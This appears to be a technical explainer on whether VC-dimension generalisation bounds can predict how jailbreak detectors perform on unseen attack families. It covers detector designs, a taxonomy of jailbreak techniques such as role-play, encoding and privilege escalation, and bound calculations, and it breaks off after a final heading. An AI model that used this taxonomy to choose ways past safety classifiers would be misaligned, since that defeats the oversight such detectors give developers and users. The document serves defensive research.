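# Can VC-style generalisation bounds predict how jailbreak detectors perform on unseen attack families?

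## What is a jailbreak detector, and what would it mean to predict its errors?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, meant to make a large language model produce output its developer has tried to prevent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes jailbreaks as prompting strategies for getting around safeguards and extracting harmful information. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's main user and works through ordinary queries.

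Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training fails often enough that many developers also run a separate classifier alongside the model. A jailbreak detector is a classifier of this kind that labels a prompt as an attack or as benign, so that the system can block flagged prompts or send them for closer review. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, uses the broader term "guardrail", which also covers tools that inspect the model's answer. It counts a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model produces something harmful.

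Developers train detectors on known attacks and then rely on them against attacks written later. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule learned from examples will work on further examples, provides upper bounds on a classifier's error on new data. The best-known bounds depend on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. Whether such a bound can predict a detector's performance on a new kind of attack depends largely on what "new" means.

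### How detectors reach a verdict

Most detectors compute a numerical score for each prompt and flag the prompt if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. They differ in how they compute the score.

A linear probe is a linear classifier applied to a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model, usually a small one, trained further on labelled prompts to output a score for the text. A language model used as a judge receives the prompt and written instructions, and returns a verdict in words.

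Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes the inner product of one learned weight vector with the activation vector at each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the results. The Google DeepMind team also chained a probe to a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which handled only the prompts on which the probe's score was inconclusive. The chain had a lower test loss than the judge alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a similar system at Anthropic, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

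Judges are harder to tune. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave one judge model four differently worded sets of instructions and tested each on benign prompts and on prompts with malicious instructions hidden in outside data such as emails. Depending on the wording, the judge caught from 11% to 93% of the attacks and wrongly flagged from 1.4% to 18.9% of the benign prompts.

These differences affect how well the theory fits, because a VC bound needs a set of candidate classifiers fixed in advance and a labelled sample for choosing among them. Training a linear probe involves both, but a judge working from hand-written instructions has neither unless somebody chooses the instructions by testing several on labelled prompts.

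### Attack families

An attack family is a set of jailbreak prompts made by one technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) has one of the more systematic of the many existing classifications. The researchers asked 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English language model, in two-hour sessions. They then labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by attack mechanism, using seven families.

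| Family | Mechanism | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | The model takes on a role or a story in which its rules seem not to apply | 696 |
| Goal conflict | The prompt gives the model aims that clash with its safety training | 624 |
| Cognitive overload | Length or complexity draws attention away from the harmful part | 289 |
| Persuasion | The attacker argues, flatters, cites authority or applies pressure | 250 |
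| Data poisoning | Earlier turns or examples in the conversation shift the model step by step | 198 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | The request appears in an altered spelling, code or language | 139 |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker claims special permissions or a special mode | 100 |

The counts add up to 2,296, far more than the number of conversations, because most conversations combined several techniques. Treating attack families as clearly separate is therefore an idealisation. The annotators also needed a category outside the seven, "automatic attacks", for 51 conversations that relied mainly on trigger strings found earlier by computer search.

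Researchers draw the boundaries between attack families in different ways. An adversarial suffix, for example, is a string of odd-looking tokens that an optimisation program finds and attaches to a request. Wang and colleagues class it as an optimisation-based jailbreak, because they sort mostly by how the attacker produced the prompt. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, groups it with encodings and rare languages under "Language & Symbol Obfuscation". *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack taxonomies and benchmarks, says the output of one such program might count as obfuscation, a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

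How finely attacks are divided into families matters even more when testing a detector on an "unseen family". *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve families, most of which correspond to a particular attack tool. Three of the twelve are persuasive paraphrases that differ only in which language model wrote them. If a detector is trained on two of these and tested on the third, the third counts as an unseen family under this division, but not under that of Giarrusso and colleagues, which puts all three in a single persuasion family.

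Datasets differ from attack families. Fomin assembled 18 public datasets of prompts, some malicious, some benign and some mixed, and sorted the malicious inputs into only four broad families. The same technique can therefore appear in several datasets, and one dataset can contain many techniques. Datasets also have distinctive features, such as formatting, typical length and subject matter. A simple linear classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, using activations alone. Removing one dataset from training removes its distinctive features but may leave the technique in other datasets, whereas removing a family removes the technique from every dataset.

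### Three kinds of error

Each prompt $x$ has a label $y$, with $y=1$ for an attack and $y=0$ for a benign prompt. A detector is a function $h$ that assigns each prompt a label $h(x)$. The pairs $(x,y)$ come from a probability distribution $D$. Nobody can write $D$ down, but developers can collect examples from it.

Here $y=1$ marks a jailbreak attempt, whether or not it succeeds. *BELLS-O* similarly scores a detector on whether it recognises a jailbreak pattern, regardless of whether the prompt would work on any particular model. Counting only successful attacks would change the labels substantially, since only 185 of the 1,364 conversations in the Sapienza data ended in success.

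Suppose a developer trains $h$ on a sample $S$ of $m$ labelled prompts. The *training error* is the share of that sample which $h$ gets wrong:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } h(x_i) \neq y_i}{m}.$$

The *true error* is the probability of a mistake on a fresh draw from the whole distribution:

$$L_D(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(h(x) \neq y).$$

The *held-out error* is the share of prompts in a reserved sample that $h$ misclassifies. The sample comes from the same source as $S$ but is not used in training. The held-out error is an unbiased estimate of the true error because the developer fixed $h$ before looking at the reserved prompts.

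Training error, by contrast, can badly underestimate $L_D(h)$. A detector that stores every attack in $S$ and flags exactly those strings has zero training error, but it misses any attack that differs from them by even one character. The difference $L_D(h) - L_S(h)$ is the *generalisation gap*, and for this detector it is about as large as it can be.

### TPR, FPR and AUROC

A single error figure combines missed attacks and false alarms, which have very different consequences. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags.

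For example, a detector might give three attacks scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four benign prompts scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it catches two of the three attacks and flags one of the four benign prompts, so the TPR is 67% and the FPR is 25%. With the threshold at 0.8, the TPR falls to 33% and the FPR to zero. The overall error is two mistakes in seven at both thresholds.

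AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. In the example, the attack scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs of one attack and one benign prompt, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and random scores would give 0.5.

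A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a given threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of stored benign and malicious examples. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of suffix attacks, but it caught only 11.4% of them at a threshold chosen to keep the FPR near 5%. The missed attacks scored in a narrow band just below the threshold, so lowering it enough to raise the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the TPR from 11.4% to 100%.

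The three measures matter for the theory because the textbook VC bound concerns $L_D(h)$, the overall error, and overall error depends on how common attacks are. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are attacks. Then

$$L_D(h) = (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + \pi\,(1-\text{TPR}).$$

If half the prompts in $D$ are attacks, a guarantee that the error is at most 1% implies that the detector misses at most 2% of attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the same guarantee allows the detector to miss every attack, since a detector that never flags anything has an error of 0.1%. Rare families similarly have little effect on the TPR in the formula, which is an average weighted by how often each family occurs. A detector that misses every attack from a family making up 2% of attacks loses at most two percentage points of TPR.

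### Two predictions

People who ask whether a detector "generalises" may have either of two predictions in mind.

The *same-source prediction* uses the training error to predict the error on new prompts from the same sources. For example, a developer who has collected role-play attacks and encoded requests may want to know how the detector will do on more of both, in the same proportions and mixed with the same kind of benign traffic. The training prompts and the new prompts are both drawn from $D$.

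The *new-family prediction* goes from there to the error on a family absent from training. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, give the idea a compact form. They treat each known attack source, meaning one attack method used against one target model, as a distribution of its own, $P_1$ to $P_K$, and they call a source unseen if its distribution is not on the list. Replace the known attacks in $D$ with attacks from an unseen family and the result is a different distribution, $D'$. The error that the developer will actually face splits into parts:

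$$L_{D'}(h) = L_S(h) + \big(L_D(h) - L_S(h)\big) + \big(L_{D'}(h) - L_D(h)\big).$$

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which is the subject of the same-source prediction. The last bracket is the increase in error from moving to the new family. If the benign traffic and the share of attacks stay the same, this increase equals $\pi$ times the drop in TPR from the old families to the new one. It can be negative, since the new family may be easier to catch than the old ones.

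Benign traffic can also change. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give a 5% FPR on curated instructions, then ran MTK on prompts from real users. The FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2% across four language models.

Experiments can measure both predictions if they test them separately. Fomin trained a probe and tested it both on held-out prompts from the training datasets and on whole datasets left out of training. The AUROC was 0.997 on the first test and 0.912 on the second. A paper that reports only the first kind of figure has tested only the same-source prediction, no matter how many attack techniques its test set contains.

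Classical VC theory addresses the same-source prediction. It bounds the generalisation gap for any distribution $D$, using the sample size and the flexibility of the set of classifiers, but the bound does not involve $D'$. The practical question is the new-family prediction, because adversaries typically respond to a working defence by developing new attacks, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A bound would also be most useful for this prediction. Developers can already check the same-source prediction without any theory, by setting aside some labelled prompts before training, but they cannot set aside prompts from a family that does not exist yet.

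## How do VC dimension and structural risk minimisation bound a classifier's error?

A VC bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap that holds for every classifier in a class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the first proof of such a bound in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968.

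The VC dimension is usually written $h$ and the sample size $n$, so $f$ will stand for a detector and $S$ for the training sample of $n$ labelled prompts.

### One detector, fixed in advance

Suppose a developer settles on a detector $f$ before drawing the sample. Each prompt then contributes a 1 if $f$ gets it wrong and a 0 if not, and $L_S(f)$ is the average of these $n$ numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it gives

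$$P\big(|L_S(f)-L_D(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the two errors differ by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 prompts and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 1.4 percentage points.

This argument relies on both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. Hoeffding's inequality needs the prompts to be independent, and fifty paraphrases of one template are not fifty independent draws. Identical distribution ensures that $f$ has the same probability, $L_D(f)$, of misclassifying each sampled prompt and the next prompt drawn from $D$.

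The inequality does not depend on how complicated $f$ is, so a detector with a billion weights has the same margin of 1.4 points as one with ten. The same formula gives the margin for a held-out error, where $n$ is the number of held-out prompts.

### Choosing a detector after seeing the data

The developer picks a detector because it does well on the training data $S$, so the choice depends on $S$. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) stress that Hoeffding's inequality covers only a function that does not depend on the training data.

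Training error can be misleading when a detector is chosen after its results are seen. If 1,000 detectors label the same ten prompts by coin toss, each has a true error of 50% and about a 0.1% chance of labelling all ten correctly. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 62%. A developer who keeps the best performer will therefore probably see a training error of zero, even though that detector's true error is still 50%.

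The remedy is to bound the largest gap anywhere in the hypothesis class, since the chosen detector's gap cannot exceed it. If the class contains $M$ detectors, the probability that at least one has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$P\big(\text{some } f \text{ has } |L_S(f)-L_D(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

This step is the union bound. The final margin grows slowly with $M$, because $M$ enters it only through a logarithm. With 10,000 prompts, choosing among 1,000 detectors widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.3 points. Choosing the best of four sets of instructions for a judge model widens it to 1.6.

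But a linear probe has real-valued weights, so its class contains infinitely many detectors and the sum gives no useful bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced $M$ with the number of ways the class can label a finite set of prompts.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension $h$ is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. If there is no largest set, the VC dimension is infinite.

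A straight line can classify points in a plane by labelling those on one side as attacks and those on the other as benign. Three points at the corners of a triangle have $2^3=8$ possible labellings. In two of these, all three points have the same label, and a line that passes outside the triangle can produce either one. In the other six, one point differs from the other two, and a line can separate it by cutting off that corner of the triangle. Lines therefore shatter these three points, because they can produce all eight labellings.

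No set of four points can be separated by a line under every possible labelling. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, a line cannot separate it as an attack from three benign corners, because any half-plane that contains the corners also contains everything between them. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, a line cannot separate two opposite corners labelled attack from the other two labelled benign, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. If the points all fall on a single line, a middle point cannot be separated from neighbours on either side that have the opposite label. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

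The definition requires only that *some* set of $h$ points can be shattered, so lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 even though they cannot shatter three collinear points.

With $d$ numerical features in place of two, a linear classifier with an intercept flags a prompt when $w\cdot x+b>0$, where $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights and $b$ is the intercept. Its VC dimension is $d+1$. Showing this takes two arguments, one for each direction:

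- *At least $d+1$.* Use the origin and the $d$ points that have a single feature equal to 1 and the rest 0. Write the desired labels as $+1$ and $-1$, set $b$ to half the label of the origin, and set each weight to the label of the corresponding point. Every score then has the right sign.
- *At most $d+1$.* For any $d+2$ points $x_i$ there are numbers $a_i$, not all zero, with $\sum a_i x_i=0$ and $\sum a_i=0$, because these are only $d+1$ equations in $d+2$ unknowns. It follows that $\sum a_i(w\cdot x_i+b)=0$ for every linear classifier. Now ask for the label "attack" where $a_i$ is positive and "benign" elsewhere. The positive $a_i$ would multiply positive scores and the negative $a_i$ would multiply scores of zero or less, so the sum would be above zero, which is impossible.

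The VC dimension is often similar to the number of adjustable parameters, but the two can differ greatly. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives the example of a classifier on the number line that outputs the sign of $\sin(\alpha x)$. Its only parameter is $\alpha$, but its VC dimension is infinite, because $\alpha$ can be chosen to produce any labelling of however many of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on we include. A developer who has already fixed a detector's scoring function and chooses only the threshold is also adjusting one parameter, but this class has VC dimension 1, because moving the threshold can produce only $n+1$ labellings of $n$ prompts with different scores.

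### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

Let $\Pi(n)$ be the largest number of different labellings that a class can produce on $n$ points. Up to $n=h$ it equals $2^n$. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah found independently, limits its growth after that:

$$\Pi(n) \le \sum_{i=0}^{h}\binom{n}{i} \le \left(\frac{en}{h}\right)^h \quad\text{for } n\ge h.$$

Growth is therefore at most polynomial in $n$. For lines in the plane the numbers run as follows.

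| Points | All labellings | Limit from the lemma ($h=3$) | Most that lines can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 | 92 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 | 382 |

The proof in Vapnik and Chervonenkis removes one of the $n$ points. Suppose the class produces $a+b$ labellings on the remaining $n-1$ points, of which $a$ extend to the removed point in only one way and $b$ extend in both ways. The total on $n$ points is then $a+2b = (a+b)+b$. The $b$ labellings that extend in both ways cannot shatter any set of $h$ points, because adding the removed point would give a shattered set of $h+1$. So $a+b$ is at most the limit for $n-1$ points and dimension $h$, $b$ is at most the limit for $n-1$ points and dimension $h-1$, and these two limits add up to the one in the lemma.

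### The proof of the bound

Counting labellings does not help directly, because $L_D(f)$ depends on how $f$ labels every possible prompt, not just those in a sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by using a second, hypothetical sample $S'$ of $n$ prompts, now known as the *ghost sample*. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the proof considers what would have happened if such a sample had been available.

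Suppose some detector in the class has a training error more than $\varepsilon$ away from its true error. Which detector that is depends on $S$, but $S'$ had no part in the matter, so with respect to $S'$ the detector is fixed. If $n\ge 2/\varepsilon^2$, its error on $S'$ falls within $\varepsilon/2$ of $L_D(f)$ at least half the time. Whenever it does, the errors on $S$ and $S'$ differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Writing $\sup_f$ for the largest value over the class,

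$$P\big(\sup_f |L_S(f)-L_D(f)|>\varepsilon\big) \le 2P\big(\sup_f |L_S(f)-L_{S'}(f)|>\varepsilon/2\big).$$

This step assumes that the ghost prompts are independent of $S$ and of one another. It also assumes that the prompts are identically distributed, because otherwise the error on $S'$ would settle around a number other than $L_D(f)$.

Next, we pair each prompt in $S$ with the prompt at the same position in $S'$. We toss a fair coin for each pair and swap the two prompts if it lands heads. Since all $2n$ prompts are independent draws from $D$, the swapped samples have the same joint distribution as the originals, so a bound for one also holds for the other. This step again needs both assumptions. If $S'$ came from a different distribution, as it would with a new attack family, swapping would change the joint distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over every ordering of the $2n$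 prompts, but the coin tosses give the same exponent with a shorter proof.

Swapping lets us hold the $2n$ prompts fixed and treat the coins as the only source of chance. Consider a detector that makes 20 mistakes on the pooled prompts. For it to make no mistakes on $S$, all 20 must land in $S'$, which has a probability of less than one in a million. In general, by Hoeffding's inequality, a single detector's error rates on the two samples differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$. The coins are independent by construction, so this calculation needs no further assumptions about the data.

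The class may still contain infinitely many detectors, but any two that label all $2n$ prompts identically make identical mistakes and count as one. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, at most $(2en/h)^h$ distinct cases remain. The union bound adds up their probabilities, and with the factor of 2 from the ghost sample the result is

$$P\big(\sup_f |L_S(f)-L_D(f)|>\varepsilon\big) \le 4\left(\frac{2en}{h}\right)^h e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

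Neither the count nor the addition requires independence or identical distribution. As $n$ grows, the exponential term shrinks faster than the polynomial term grows, so the probability falls to zero. With an infinite VC dimension, the count would be $2^{2n}$, which grows faster than the exponential term shrinks, and the bound would never become useful.

The largest gap between training error and true error across a class of classifiers shrinks to zero as the training sample grows, whatever the distribution, if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents this as the central result of the field.

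### Vapnik's bound

Setting the last expression equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{8\,[h(\ln(2n/h)+1)+\ln(4/\delta)]/n}$. Vapnik later refined the argument and removed the 8. In the form that Burges takes from Vapnik's 1995 book, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$L_D(f) \le L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h)+1)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

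The square root is the complexity penalty. The probability $1-\delta$ refers to the draw of the training sample. With $\delta=0.05$, the inequality would fail for at most one training sample in twenty. Burges calls it remarkable that the distribution $D$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Anyone who knows $h$, $n$ and the training error can compute the bound, which holds provided that the training data and the later data are drawn independently from the same $D$.

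With 1,000 prompts and $\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points for a single detector fixed in advance. Choosing a threshold on a fixed score ($h=1$) raises the margin to 11.4 points, and choosing a line in the plane ($h=3$) raises it to 16.4. The margin keeps growing with $h$, and Burges calculated that for 10,000 examples it exceeds 1 once $h$ is more than about 37% of the sample size. The bound is then *vacuous*, since no error rate can be above 1.

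Vapnik and Chervonenkis stated their theorem for events in general, so it applies to the event "$f$ flags the prompt" as well as to the one used above, "$f$ gets the prompt wrong". Applied to a random sample of attacks alone, the theorem bounds the difference between the TPR in training and the TPR on new attacks from the same distribution, with $n$ now equal to the number of attacks. It bounds the corresponding difference in FPR when applied to a random sample of benign prompts. Bounding the rates separately is useful for detectors because overall error is not very informative when attacks are rare, although each bound has a smaller $n$.

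### How loose is it?

Burges tried to violate the bound with what he calls a notebook classifier. It stores the labels of the first $m$ training examples and gives every other example the same label. Its VC dimension is $m$. Suppose the two labels are equally common, there are 10,000 training examples, and the notebook stores 1,000 labels. The training error is then about 45% and the true error 50%, a gap of 5 points. Vapnik's penalty is 63 points. The bound holds, but the penalty is more than twelve times the actual gap, even for a classifier designed to generalise badly.

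The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for the worst distribution and the worst classifier in the class. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that critics often object to this, since sensible training procedures do not tend to pick the worst classifier. A large VC dimension also does not imply poor performance. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new prompt the label of the most similar stored example, has infinite VC dimension and can still work well.

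The worst-case rate cannot be improved much. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) starts from the classical lower bound, which shows that for some classes, keeping every gap below $\varepsilon$ requires a sample size at least proportional to $(h+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Vapnik's bound requires the same sample size up to constants and a logarithmic factor. However, *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) points out that a result for some classes need not hold for linear classifiers.

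There is more room to improve the constants. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, compared Vapnik's bound with a later one that has no logarithmic factor. The later bound is tighter only when the sample size is around $10^{335}$ times the VC dimension. They made more progress by tightening steps in Vapnik's proof. They adjusted the size of the ghost sample and replaced the exponential inequality with exact probabilities for how a given number of mistakes divides between the real and ghost samples. In their numerical comparisons, the new bound was almost never vacuous, even with 100 examples.

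Low training error can also tighten the bound. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, presented in 1991, gives a variant whose penalty depends on the training error. When that error is zero, the bound on the true error is no longer the square root but four times the quantity under it, with a slightly different $\delta$ term. This bound is tighter when the ordinary penalty is below about 0.25, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to $h/n$.

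### Structural risk minimisation

A small class has a small penalty, but it may contain no good classifier. Burges compares a class that is too large to a botanist with a photographic memory, who denies that a new tree is a tree because it has a different number of leaves from any she has seen. A class that is too small is like her lazy brother, who thinks anything green is a tree.

Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out in a 1974 book, is a procedure for balancing training error against a penalty for VC dimension. Before looking at the data, the developer arranges classifiers into nested classes $H_1\subset H_2\subset H_3\subset\dots$ with increasing VC dimension. They then find the classifier with the lowest training error in each class, add the penalty for that class, and keep the classifier with the lowest sum. Because the choice of class also depends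 on the data, the bounds for all the classes must hold simultaneously. With $K$ classes, using $\delta/K$ in place of $\delta$ in each penalty is enough to ensure this.

Suppose a linear detector uses a list of numerical features whose order the developer fixed in advance. The smallest class uses the first 9 features, the next uses the first 99, and the largest uses all 999. The training set has 20,000 prompts, and $\delta=0.05$ is split among the three classes.

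| Features | VC dimension | Training error | Penalty | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 20% | 7.0 points | 27.0% |
| 99 | 100 | 4% | 18.8 points | 22.8% |
| 999 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 48.4 points | 48.9% |

SRM picks the detector with 99 features, even though the one with 999 makes an eighth as many training errors. The choice depends on the amount of data. With the same training error rates but only 2,000 prompts, the bounds for 9, 99 and 999 features would be 39.4%, 52.7% and more than 100%, so SRM would pick the 9-feature detector. With 20 million prompts, the bounds would be 20.3%, 4.8% and 2.9%, and SRM would pick the 999-feature detector.

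The developer has to fix the order of the features before looking at the training data. If the developer instead searched all 999 features for the 9 that fit the data best, the class would be much larger than the one in the first row of the table, and the penalty of 7.0 points would be too small.

SRM picks the classifier with the lowest upper bound on error, which may not be the one with the lowest true error. A bound that is far too high can still rank classes of classifiers correctly if it is too high by a similar amount for each. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues found something like this in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, an early test on handwritten digits with 600 images for training and 600 for testing. They varied the strength of weight decay, a regularisation method. The setting with the lowest bound also had the lowest test error, about half the error with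 almost no weight decay. They had to rescale the bound to show it on the same graph as the error rates.

Guyon and colleagues obtained that result by replacing the VC dimension with an "effective" capacity, which they estimated partly from the training images. For their largest model, which had 66,049 weights, the estimate was 196. The theorem does not guarantee a bound based on such an estimate. If they had used the number of weights instead, the bound for that model would have been far too loose to be informative.

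### Regularisation and margins

Weight decay adds $\gamma\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the training loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. Vapnik describes it as a form of SRM. If the training loss is convex, minimising it with this term gives the same answer as minimising it alone among classifiers with $\lVert w\rVert\le C$, for some matching $C$. A larger $\gamma$ corresponds to a smaller $C$, and the classes are nested as $C$ increases. Developers usually choose $\gamma$ by checking performance on held-out data instead of computing a penalty.

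The correspondence has a gap, however. Halving all the weights and the intercept of a linear classifier leaves every label unchanged, so a limit on the size of the weights does not by itself reduce the VC dimension. It does so only in combination with a required *margin*, a minimum distance $\rho$ between the separating boundary and the data. If a classifier must give every attack a score of at least 1 and every benign prompt a score of at most $-1$, then smaller weights mean a wider margin. For data inside a ball of radius $R$, von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the limit

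$$h \le \min\left\{d,\ \frac{4R^2}{\rho^2}\right\}+1.$$

With $R=1$ and $\rho=0.2$, the VC dimension is at most 101, whether there are 1,000 features or a million. This is the main way VC theory can give a useful bound for a linear classifier with more features than training examples.

The basic theorem requires a class fixed in advance, but a developer learns the margin only after training, so the theorem does not apply directly. The large-margin version replaces the training error with the share of training examples that are misclassified or closer to the boundary than $\rho$. A larger $\rho$ lowers the penalty but tends to raise that share.

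## What do these bounds say about a real jailbreak detector?

Vapnik's bound limits the generalisation gap to 44 percentage points for a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors in use, when the training set is large. The bound sets no limit for most larger detectors.

### A linear probe on 104,634 prompts

The main probe that Fomin trained reads 4,096 activations from the final layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, so its VC dimension $h$ is 4,097. The full collection has 105,034 prompts. Leaving out HarmBench, a dataset of 400 harmful requests, gives a training set of $n=104{,}634$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(4/\delta)=\ln 80\approx 4.4$. The first step is

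$$\ln\frac{2n}{h}+1=\ln\frac{209{,}268}{4{,}097}+1\approx 4.933,$$

and the penalty is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}097\times 4.933+4.4}{104{,}634}}\approx\sqrt{0.193}\approx 0.44.$$

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% leaves the penalty at 0.44, because nearly all of the numerator comes from the VC dimension.

Even if the probe made no training errors, its true error could therefore be as high as 44%. The bound is not vacuous, but a detector that never flagged anything would have an error of 47%, because that is the share of malicious prompts in the collection. Vapnik's variant for zero training error gives a looser bound in this case, 77%.

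Applied to the roughly 49,000 attacks alone, the bound allows the TPR to fall by up to 59 points from training attacks to new attacks from the same distribution. A probe that caught every training attack would therefore have a guaranteed TPR of 41% on new ones. Reducing the penalty on overall error to 5 points would require about 16 million labelled prompts.

The measured error is far lower. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which contain 48,904 prompts in total. The accuracies Fomin reports for these test sets give an overall error of about 2%.

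### Larger detectors and smaller samples

Vapnik's penalty passes 1 once the VC dimension exceeds about 37% of the sample size $n$. The penalty never needs to exceed about $\sqrt{2\ln 2}$, or 1.18, because no class can label $2n$ prompts in more than $2^{2n}$ ways. Several realistic detectors reach this limit.

| Detector | VC dimension | Training prompts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 4,096 activations | 4,097 | 104,634 | 0.44 |
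| Linear probe, 131,072 sparse features | 131,073 | 104,634 | 1.18 |
| Two-layer network, 2.1 million weights | about 2 million or more | 104,634 | 1.18 |
| Linear probe, 4,096 activations | 4,097 | 1,600 | 1.18 |
| Fine-tuned transformer, 0.6 billion weights | probably 0.6 billion or more | 104,634 | 1.18 |

The sparse features in the second row come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. In the one Fomin used, an average of 47 features are active per token. This sparsity does not lower the VC dimension of linear classifiers on such lists, because the shattered set in the earlier proof contains only the origin and points with a single non-zero feature.

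Limiting how many features the probe may *use* does reduce the penalty. There are about $e^{441}$ ways to choose 50 features out of 131,072, and each choice gives a class with VC dimension 51. Counting the labellings from all these classes together gives a penalty of 9.4 points, which holds even if the developer picks the 50 features after seeing the data. However, the training error may well be higher with only 50 features.

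The two-layer network has 512 hidden units, and nearly all its 2.1 million weights connect them to the 4,096 activations. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) states that the VC dimension of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers. Because the network has far more weights than there are prompts (about 105,000), the exact constant makes no difference.

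Even the VC dimension is uncertain for fine-tuned transformers. The smallest of the five guardrail models in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026), Qwen3Guard-0.6B, has 0.6 billion parameters by its maker's count. Yang and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of a transformer with $W$ weights, $L$ layers and inputs of $T$ tokens is at most of order $LW\log(TW)$, and that some transformers nearly reach this limit. Their theorem assumes no layer normalisation and "hard" attention, in which each position draws only on the highest-scoring positions. Commercial guardrail models use layer normalisation and generally use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. Yang and colleagues exclude softmax because it can imitate sigmoid units, for which the known bounds are much worse.

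A later paper, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does cover softmax attention. It shows that the VC dimension grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length and, for some transformers, at least linearly with input length. These growth rates do not give the VC dimension of Qwen3Guard. If we assume just one unit of VC dimension per weight, a developer fine-tuning all the model's weights would need about 1.6 billion labelled prompts before Vapnik's penalty fell below 1.

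### Why detectors do well anyway

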